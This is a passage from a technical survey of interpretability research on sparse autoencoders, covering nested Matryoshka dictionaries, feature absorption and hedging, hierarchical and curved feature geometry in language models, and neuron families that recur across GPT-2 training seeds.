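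Researchers could test any split with the method suggested earlier for supernodes, shifting activity between members while keeping the total fixed. In the base64 family, for example, they could replace the letter feature's contribution with an equally strong one from the digit feature. If the model's later predictions stayed the same, merging the two features would lose nothing, at least on the prompts tested.

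## Do nested dictionaries recover a hierarchy in the model?

Training an ordinary SAE does not favor keeping a general feature once narrower features can replace it. The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the training so that general features survive alongside specific ones. Its dictionary therefore has levels, from broad features to narrow ones. These levels could match a hierarchy in the network, but the training could also produce them even if the network has no such hierarchy.

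### How nesting works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features of a dictionary in order and choose several prefix sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. A prefix of size m consists of the first m features, and the largest prefix is the whole dictionary. Every prefix has to reconstruct the activations without the features that come after it, and the loss adds up the errors:

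L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ + b)‖² + αL′,

where the sum runs over the prefix sizes. Here x is the vector of activations, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant offset. L′ is a standard extra term that keeps features from falling silent for good, and α is its weight.

For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used a dictionary of 65,536 features, with nested prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features are used in all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 are used in only one. Features that help on many inputs therefore tend to come early in the order.

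The prefix sizes can stay fixed throughout training or be drawn at random for each batch. Fixed prefixes scored slightly better on Gemma, so the main experiments use them.

### Why absorption stops paying

Take the earlier example of absorption, with a parent property on 10% of tokens and a child property on 2% that always implies it. Suppose their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the parent's feature lies inside a prefix while the child's lies outside. On the tokens that have both properties, the two solutions compare as follows:

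| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error of the prefix | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |

The prefix misses only the child's direction when the features are separate, but it misses both directions under absorption because the parent's feature is inactive. These tokens make up 2% of the total, so absorption removes an average of 0.02 active features per token and adds 0.02 to the prefix's error. If training adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, absorption reduces the penalty by 0.02λ, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above 1. An ordinary SAE has no prefix term, so absorption lowers its loss at any positive λ.

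The threshold depends on how many times the loss counts the penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, a study of Matryoshka SAEs discussed below, the loss includes a penalty for every prefix. Silencing the parent's feature then reduces the penalty by 0.02λ in the prefix and another 0.02λ in the whole dictionary, so the threshold falls to 0.5. The Gemma dictionaries have no explicit penalty and instead fix the average number of active features, so absorption lowers the loss if the freed activation reduces the error more elsewhere.

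This protection works only if some prefix contains the parent's feature and not the child's. If both are among the first 2,048 features, fixed prefixes never separate them, and the incentive for absorption remains. Random prefixes can separate almost any two features in some batch. This is a reason to prefer them despite their slightly lower scores.

### Toy trees, children's stories and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known hierarchy. They arranged properties in a tree, gave each a direction in a 20-dimensional space, and allowed a property to appear only when its parent did. An ordinary SAE with the correct number of features absorbed the parent features into their children. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly, and its parent features stayed active when the children appeared. The researchers helped it by adjusting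 its penalty to match the true average number of active properties, which nobody knows for a real network.

The next example comes from a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fires on words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features has a feature for "Lily" but also a general feature for female words that has no such gaps.

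The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an ordinary SAE of the same size and an average of 40 active features per token:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the spelling test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The small loss in reconstruction is what one would expect from a method that forbids some efficient solutions. Training also took about 50% longer.

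Matryoshka SAEs also did well on probing and concept removal. For probing, the researchers trained a classifier on the single most relevant feature for each of 35 tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. Matryoshka SAEs beat the ordinary design at every level of sparsity. For concept removal, the researchers trained classifiers on biased data, such as data in which every nurse was female. They then ablated the gender features and checked whether the classifiers judged professions more accurately. Matryoshka SAEs clearly outperformed six other designs on this test.

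These results show that nesting separates concepts more cleanly. But the concept-removal tests measure classifiers that take the network's activations as input, so they don't show whether the network itself relies on the general features.

The chess and Othello networks allow a stricter check because their board states are known. On these networks, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage, and they did slightly worse than the other designs when many features were active. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess network's small hidden layer may explain the worse results. It may also matter that facts such as which piece is on a square have few levels of hierarchy for nesting to preserve.

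### Levels without branches

The nested loss sorts the Gemma dictionary's features into five groups, but it has no term for pairs of features, so it doesn't determine which feature in a later group belongs under which feature in an earlier one. When the prefixes are fixed, the order within a group is also arbitrary, because swapping two features in the same group leaves the loss unchanged.

Such levels would appear even in data with no hierarchy. If a hundred properties occurred independently, some common and others rare, the early prefixes would favour the common ones because they contribute more to the reconstruction. An analyst could easily mistake this ordering for a hierarchy.

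The order can also put a specific feature before a general one. A property's average contribution to the squared activations is its frequency multiplied by the square of its length. A parent that is active on 10% of tokens with length 1 contributes 0.10 per token, while a child that is active on 2% with length 3 contributes 0.18. A prefix with room for only one of them would account for more of the squared activations by including the child.

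To display trees for the children's-story model, Bussmann and colleagues had to link features from dictionaries of different sizes afterwards. They compared two features' activations only on tokens where the narrower feature was active, and drew a link if a scaled similarity exceeded 0.6. This rule gave some features more than one parent, so they kept only the most similar parent to make the drawing a tree. They warn against reading the tree as the full structure of the model.

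The number of levels is also the analyst's choice. Compared with dictionaries with five prefixes, those with three damaged the model's predictions less but had more feature absorption. Those with ten had slightly less absorption than those with five, but they did more damage and their features were less readable. Bussmann and colleagues consider five a reasonable compromise and say that the exact number isn't critical. If the network had a natural number of levels, it might show up in this comparison, but the scores show only a gradual trade-off. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features return in another run.

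### Hedging in the narrow prefixes

An early prefix acts as a small dictionary, so it is prone to hedging, which means blending correlated properties into one feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this to the reconstruction error. When there is room for only one feature, reconstructing two properties imperfectly can give a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

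The parent and child from the absorption example show how this works. The parent appears alone on 8% of tokens and with the child on 2%. Suppose the prefix has one feature, whose direction is at an angle θ from the parent's and leans towards the child's. Leaving out the constant offset, the squared activation that this feature captures per token is

0.08 cos²θ + 0.02 (cos θ + sin θ)².

This is largest when tan 2θ = 0.5, or θ ≈ 13°. The best direction therefore contains about 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent, and the prefix's error falls from 0.020 to 0.015. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on data with the same proportions and found a ratio of about a quarter.

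A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the blended feature fires on the same tokens as a pure parent feature would. In a Matryoshka SAE, the losses on the later prefixes penalize the blend, since it causes errors wherever the parent appears alone. The learned feature ends up between the blended feature and the pure parent feature.

The researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old feature had been carrying part of a new one, its direction should shift when the new feature takes over that part. They measured these shifts against an SAE that had the same extra training without new features, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, and was still present at 65,536. The first prefix in the Gemma experiment has 2,048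 features, well within the range where hedging was severe.

In one case, two features resemble a parent and child. The researchers added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a style sheet but has other uses.

Absorption removes part of a child from its parent's feature, while hedging adds part of it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by multiplying each prefix's loss by a weight. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost the correct features. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked best on probing, feature splitting and one test of concept removal. This gives the smallest of the five prefixes a weight of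 0.32. Higher weights did better on a second concept-removal test, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

They also show that no single weight suits every feature. The weight partly determines how much of its child features a general feature contains, which affects how we interpret the early features. A feature labelled "female words" might represent a category in the network or a blend of that category and its most common members.

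### Building in more structure

A different approach changes how the SAE decides which features are active. An ordinary SAE, including the Matryoshka kind, reads all its features from the activations at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses matching pursuit, an older method that chooses features one at a time:

1. Find the feature whose direction best matches the activations.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
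3. Repeat with what remains, up to a set number of steps.

Suppose the activations are 2p + c₁, where p is the direction for "animal" and c₁ is the direction for "bird". The direction for "fish", c₂, is at right angles to p but has a similarity of 0.6 with c₁. An encoder that scores every direction at once gives "fish" a score of 0.6, although no fish is present. Matching pursuit first picks "animal" and subtracts it, which leaves c₁. It then picks "bird" and subtracts that, which leaves nothing, so it never picks "fish".

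The method therefore suits hierarchies in which concepts on different levels are at right angles, while concepts on the same level may overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that existing SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, misrepresent the structure of artificial trees of this kind and that matching pursuit preserves it. But the artificial data had the geometry the method was built for, so the result can't show that language models have that geometry.

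Matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either. A feature in the combined direction of "animal" and "bird" would represent both in one step and leave a step free for another feature. The method also picks features by the size of their contribution, so a strong specific feature can come before a weak general one.

An architecture can also build in the links by giving each general feature its own small set of child features, which can fire only when their parent does. An analyst could then read the tree directly from the dictionary, but every child would have exactly one parent even if the network's concepts don't fit a tree. A feature for blue squares, for example, would have to go under either "blue" or "square".

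### Right angles between parents and children

All these designs can find a hierarchy partly because they assume one, so evidence from the network that doesn't rely on a dictionary would help. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for a hierarchy in the unembedding vectors. A language model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it computes the token's logit by taking the dot product of that vector and the final residual stream.

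Park and colleagues argue that a child concept's vector should equal its parent's vector plus a second vector at right angles to the parent's. If "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "bird" could be (1, 1, 0) and "fish" (1, 0, 1). Moving from "fish" to "bird" then changes the last two numbers but not the first, which represents "animal". We would want this if the model can change which kind of animal it represents without changing whether it represents an animal. They also represent a category, such as the kinds of animal, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner per member.

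The researchers tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 models using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links specific nouns to more general ones. They reported that the geometry matched their predictions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that this geometry appears almost everywhere. They repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found similar right angles and polytopes. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained unembedding vectors had the same geometry.

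Part of the explanation is whitening, a step that rescales the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all the token vectors at right angles to one another. Take six tokens, a to f, and invent two categories, {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. Let each category's vector be the average of its members. The difference between a and its category is then at right angles to the category:

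(a + b + c)/3 · [a − (a + b + c)/3] = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The categories mean nothing, yet they pass the test. (The original example adds the members instead of averaging them, in which case this product is 1 − 3 = −2 and the test fails.)

Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, so the angles can't all be exactly 90 degrees. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Right angles between a concept and its refinements are therefore very weak evidence of a hierarchy.

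### A hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, make a more specific prediction. They note that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their data, the average association between words falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step along the tree. They work out how word vectors should vary if this association determined their similarities.

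One example tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. With the fitted rate of decline, the four largest eigenvalues of its similarity matrix are about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first direction of variation has the same sign for all seven words. The second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before finer ones in any full binary tree, provided the association is positive and falls steadily with distance.

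They tested this on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, using Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors and word embeddings computed directly from co-occurrence. In both cases, the main directions of variation matched the prediction far better than when they shuffled the words among the vectors. The result was similar with and without whitening.

This control addresses the objection by Golechha and colleagues, because nonsense categories would do no better than shuffled words. The vectors seem to reflect the WordNet hierarchy.

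Nava and Wyart also repeated the right-angle test by Park and colleagues. Gemma's vectors passed, and so did vectors built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone. When they replaced the true parents with wrong ones, the angles were far from 90 degrees, but this second control shows much less than the first. In the six-letter example, *a* passes at 90 degrees with its own category and fails at 120 degrees with the other, even though both categories are meaningless. The test mainly detects whether *a* belongs to the list used to compute the parent's vector.

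The simple embeddings contain a hierarchy even though they are built only by counting word pairs, with no later computation that could use it. Nava and Wyart conclude that such geometry in a language model needn't come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies, though it may still be useful to the model. A dictionary with broad and narrow levels could therefore describe the activations correctly without providing any evidence of how later layers use them.

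Unembedding vectors describe single tokens at the model's output, whereas Bussmann and colleagues trained their dictionary on a middle layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to middle layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players. Comparing its representations with Matryoshka features from the same layer would be a natural next step.

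### What would a causal test look like?

The causal claim in a feature hierarchy is that later computation uses a parent feature in the same way whichever child is present. The parent does not cause its children. For example, "Female word" and "Lily" can be active at the same layer without either influencing the other.

Interventions on single groups of features don't establish that nested dictionaries recover a hierarchy in the model. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a Matryoshka SAE on a clothing recommender's product vectors. They report that early features cover broad categories and later ones cover narrower categories. Changing features associated with women's clothing shifted the gender mix of the recommendations but left most of the recommended items in place. These features affect the output, but the intervention doesn't test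 whether a broad feature plays the same role for each narrower category beneath it.

The children's-story model would allow a more direct test. Researchers could suppress the general feature for female words in stories about Lily, Sue and other girls. If the feature acts as a parent, the model should become less likely to continue with "she" in all these stories, including those with names that weren't used to choose the feature. Predictions that depend on the specific name, such as repeating "Lily" later in the story, should hardly change. If the feature is a blend produced by hedging, suppressing it should also worsen some of these name-specific predictions, especially for the most common names.

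The reverse intervention would replace the "Lily" feature's contribution with that of "Sue" and leave the general feature unchanged. This should change the name but not the pronoun. To rule out the effects of frequency alone, researchers could compare the general feature with others that are about as common and as strong but have no such child features. They could also run both interventions on an ordinary SAE. If its general feature is inactive on "Lily" because of absorption, suppressing it there should not affect the pronoun, even if the network treats Lily as a girl.

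## When is a feature family one continuous quantity cut into pieces?

In some families, the features are equally specific and differ only in where they fire along a scale, whereas the features in a hierarchy range from general to specific. For example, one feature might fire when a line of text has 35 to 55 characters, and the next when it has 45 to 65. Such features tile the scale, and the natural unit is the whole family because the range each one covers may depend on the dictionary.

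### Ten features or twenty

Suppose a network represents a quantity q from 0 to 100 as a point on a half circle of radius 1, so that each unit of q turns the point by 1.8°. One feature has one direction, so it can't represent the whole curve. Ten can approximate it if they point at q = 5, 15, …, 95. Let each have an activation of 1 − |q − c|/10, where c is its centre, or 0 if that is negative. A second dictionary has 20 features, with centres 5 apart (2.5, 7.5, …, 97.5) and ranges half as wide. For q = 37, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

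| | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of active features (activation) | 35 (0.8), 45 (0.2) | 37.5 (0.9), 32.5 (0.1) |
| Reconstructed point | (0.394, 0.910) | (0.397, 0.917) |
| True point | (0.397, 0.918) | (0.397, 0.918) |
| Cosine similarity of neighbouring features | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries share no features, yet they reconstruct nearly the same point. Each approximates the curve with straight segments between neighbouring features. Away from the two ends, the largest error is 1.2% of the radius with 10 features and 0.3% with 20.

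An analyst comparing the two dictionaries would see feature splitting, but a family tree would describe the splitting poorly. The new feature centred on 37.5 fires from 32.5 to 42.5, which overlaps the ranges of three old features, centred on 25, 35 and 45. The old feature centred on 35 is the closest match, but naming it as the only parent would hide the overlap with the other two.

At q = 37, doubling the activation of the feature centred on 35 makes the reconstructed vector about 80% longer but moves the value it represents only from 37 to 36. The family's total activation is 1 for every q away from the ends, so it can't distinguish between those values. Later computation depends on the position on the curve, which takes two numbers to specify here.

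### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such families in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first defined what it means for a feature to need several dimensions. By their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, so they would count as two features. A feature with a separate direction for each dog breed would also be reducible, because a dog has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because, however one rotates it, the horizontal position limits the vertical position to two values, so the coordinates are neither independent nor mutually exclusive.

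Real features satisfy these conditions only roughly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where it gives the least. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Their search has three steps:

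1. Group dictionary features that point in similar directions.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the features in one group.
3. Project the result onto pairs of principal components, and inspect or score the shape.

The first step relies on the sparsity penalty. Two features could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at most points on it. Training therefore favours more features, each active on a smaller part of the circle, with directions that lie close together.

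Among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features, the researchers found one for days of the week, one for months and one for years of the twentieth century. Each reconstructs a loop in calendar order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on one combination of the two scores, but another combination put the months 105th. The researchers had already picked out these clusters by eye, and they don't know why they found so few other readable ones.

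The days form seven separate clumps, like the corners of a heptagon, but the gaps between the clumps also represent times, as they would if the quantity were continuous. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the first landed closer to Sunday and the second closer to Tuesday.

### Counting the characters in a line

A character count can take many more values than a day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, but it has to compare the number of characters already in the line with the line's width and the length of the next word.

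In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten features track the character count. At most counts two are active, and their ranges get wider as the count rises. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions, as expected when nearly straight segments join those directions.

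A linear probe predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985) even though the model stores it along a curve, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it bends in others. The probe alone would therefore have missed the curve. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the bends are useful because 150 distinguishable counts on a single line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours.

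The bends also let the model compare two quantities by rotation. Line width has its own curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves relative to each other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between the best-aligned counts and widths from about 0.25 to close to 1. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

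It makes sense to treat the family as the unit because one rotation handles every line width, whereas a feature-by-feature description needs a long list of interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". They consider both descriptions true, and they needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt, which used only probes and interventions, failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

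They also tested the curve causally by removing its main dimensions from an early layer and comparing this with removing random dimensions. Removing the curve's dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second test used a prompt whose last line has 42 characters and no room for the next word, "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

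In Haiku, unlike in the example with 10 and 20 features, larger dictionaries didn't cut the curve more finely. Dictionaries of three sizes learned count features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the tiles. They did find some splitting by a second variable, the width of the line. Three features covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but responded differently to line width.

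### Could curves use up the dictionary?

If a dictionary did keep cutting curves more finely, it would have fewer features left for rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. Suppose concept i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when nᵢ features represent it. Training should then choose the numbers nᵢ that minimise

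p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

while keeping their total equal to the dictionary's size, N. A concept with a single direction needs only one feature, but a curve may keep benefiting from more. Say a curve is active on 1% of tokens, and one more feature would lower its loss by 0.001. The average saving is 0.00001 per token. A new feature for a concept that appears once in a million tokens saves at most 0.000001, so training would cut the curve again.

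How serious this becomes depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary features representing it. The number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation where the most common concept was a curve of this kind and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

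These rates aren't implausible. Activation frequencies in dictionaries for Gemma suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7, if each feature matches one concept. The value of 0.05 for β comes from SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre. But when that distance varied between 0.5 and 2, adding features stopped helping at about two per dimension.

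Real features probably vary in this way. Engels and colleagues found that their circles also have an intensity direction, which makes the shape more like a cone. Very fine tiling should leave many features with almost parallel neighbours, but Michaud and colleagues found few such features in the Gemma dictionaries. In one dictionary that they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each such feature never fired. Along with Haiku's stable count features, this suggests that features aren't usually wasted on curves on the scale seen in the simulation. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, partly because a curve that ripples through many dimensions might behave differently.

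### Grouping features by a shared curve

The members of a tiled family are hard to find because distant members have little in common. In the ten-feature example, the features centred on 5 and 95 point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.95) and are never active together. A method that links neighbours in a chain could still connect them, but one that compares every pair might not.

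Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the fact that members may exclude one another. They borrow the Ising model from physics, which describes units that are either on (s = 1) or off (s = −1). The probability of a pattern of active features is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after accounting for the other features. A strongly positive link means that the two features tend to fire together, and a strongly negative one means that one tends not to fire when the other does, and both count as signs that the features share a curve.

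The researchers compared measures on nine hand-labelled features from Llama 3.1 8B, the three best for each of three curves representing colours, days and temperature. Ising links and the probability that one feature fires given that another does separated the three families most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activations failed to separate them. The test was small and doesn't rule out the chaining that Engels and colleagues used. Without labels, the Ising method recovered families for colours, temperature and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

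A strong link between features isn't enough to establish that they form a curve. Dog breeds also exclude one another but have no natural order, so the analyst still has to check the shape. Features can also fail to divide a curve into neat, consecutive pieces. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries in this study had some features that respond to years with the same last digit and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround and would prefer dictionaries whose basic units are shapes.

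*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) proposes units that can add up squared projections, as in (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)². If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and x lies on the unit circle in their plane, the sum is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle θ. A single unit therefore responds to the whole circle, and the two projections give the position on it. Autoencoders trained with different constraints learned different units but recovered the same subspace, which is consistent with the subspace being a property of the network while the choice of units depends on the method. The new units also reduced reconstruction error, though that doesn't show that later layers use the shapes these units detect.

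### Does the model use the curve?

Clustering and projection can suggest curves that play no part in the computation. Gurnee and colleagues show that a rippled curve appears whenever many points, each similar to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions, so any ordered list with similar neighbours could produce one. Researchers also choose which clusters and projections to display. Engels and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 by Hanna, Liu and Variengien in which numbers formed a U shape that had no causal role. The days of the week form a circle in GPT-2, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day is two days after Monday, when guessing would give 7.

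Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so Engels and colleagues could test whether it uses its circle of days to answer them. They fitted a circle to the first five principal components of the activations on the day's token. They then moved the point to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, which removed other information about the original day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

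The fit might have produced a circle even with the days in the wrong order, because seven points can differ from their average in at most six dimensions and the fit could use five. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out this kind of problem for the helix used in addition by shuffling the numbers.

Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in the plane that their clustering had already found. A linear fit in two dimensions can turn or stretch a ring but can't reorder the days around it. A negative score means that the model prefers the new answer. On layer 8, this plane scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted in five dimensions. The plane also worked on layer 6 without refitting (−2.32), where the five-dimensional fit had no effect (0.03). This is strong evidence that the dictionary had found a plane the model uses.

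Another test is to move the model's activation along the curve from one value to another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fits smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for days, months, letters and ages. It then replaces the model's activation with each of 50 points, either along the curve or along a straight line between the same two values. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model favour Tuesday and then Wednesday. Moving along straight lines made it jump between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more probable than any single value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a curve that represents the mean of a distribution of numbers.

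Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output distributions. The correlation for months was 0.89 when they measured activation distances along the curve and 0.53 when they measured them in a straight line. The correlations for ages were above 0.99 and 0.36, respectively. They then ran the steering test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs through their natural sequence, and the resulting paths followed the bends of the activation curve. This is better evidence than the forward test because the researchers specified only the outputs.

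The experiments used layer 28 of 32, where the model is close to producing its answer, so they show less about how it uses the curve in earlier layers. The straight lines are also a weak baseline, because they cross regions where the model's activations rarely fall. A path of short straight segments from each day to the next would be a stronger baseline. If that path worked as well as the curve, the experiments would support the order of the days but not a smooth curve between them.

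## Do the same neuron families recur in networks trained from different seeds?

Researchers can check whether a group is an accident of one training run by retraining the network or the dictionary from a different seed, the number that determines the random initial weights.

### Curve detectors in image networks

In an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, some neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. As a curve in the image rotates, one neuron's activation falls and the next one's rises. Together the neurons cover the full range of orientations, much as Haiku's character-count features cover a line of text. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such a set a family, meaning features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing.

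The evidence for curve detectors is unusually thorough. Researchers drew artificial curves and found that each neuron fires only for curves near its own orientation. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, then set weights by hand to follow the same procedure. The hand-set neurons behaved much like the originals.

There is less evidence for most other families. The same team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families, such as detectors for edges, colour contrast and fur. They called the families ad hoc and suspected that some were real, but said many others were categories of convenience or groupings they had little confidence in. They had spent only a few minutes on some neurons. Even the curve family was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers and found more curve detectors,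 which had not been visible in individual neurons.

Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features form across models and tasks, but they called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They found curve detectors in four networks with different architectures, and also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an edge and coarse detail on the other. Changing the architecture is a harder test than changing the seed, but they did not count how many families failed to recur.

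They also warned that correlated neurons can detect different things. For example, a neuron for fur texture and one for dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs. To show that a feature recurs, researchers would have to characterise it separately in each network, then check that similar weights connect it to its neighbours.

### Matching neurons between language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a much larger comparison, using GPT-2 models in two sizes with five seeds for each. For each neuron in one network, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four networks, over 100 million tokens. They kept the highest correlation from each of those four.

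Among so many neurons, some will correlate fairly well with almost anything, so the researchers needed a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other network with random mixtures of those neurons and again took the highest correlation. The mixtures carry essentially the same information, but none of them is a neuron. The excess correlation is the average, over the four other networks, of

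(highest correlation with a neuron) − (highest correlation with a mixture).

If a neuron's best match averages 0.85 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, its excess is 0.60. If another neuron also averages 0.85 among neurons but 0.45 among mixtures, its excess is only 0.40. The measure therefore tests whether networks divide information among neurons in the same way, which is a stricter standard than containing the same information.

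The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.2% in GPT2-small. The researchers suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but Pythia-160M has a similar share to GPT2-medium despite being smaller.

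Compared with other neurons, universal neurons tend to have large weights and to activate rarely but strongly, as one would expect if each detects one specific thing.

### Sorting the universal neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as one for whether a token contains a digit. A neuron's score on a test is the share of the variance in its activation that the test explains. Suppose 10% of tokens follow a comma, and a neuron's activation is 10 on those tokens and 0 on all others. A test for whether a token follows a comma explains all the variance, so the score is 1. If the activation is 10 on only half of those tokens and 0 on all others, the score falls to 0.47.

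The most common families were:

| Family | What the activation depends on | Where the neurons are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Whether the current token is a particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | The token before the current one | Most often layers 4–6 |
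| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation or plurals | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine or places in Canada | Not tied to a stated range of layers |

The researchers call this a partial taxonomy. As with the arithmetic heuristics, they can assign a neuron only to a family that someone has written a test for. Semantic neurons are the hardest to test for, and the researchers say they left many interpretable ones uncategorised.

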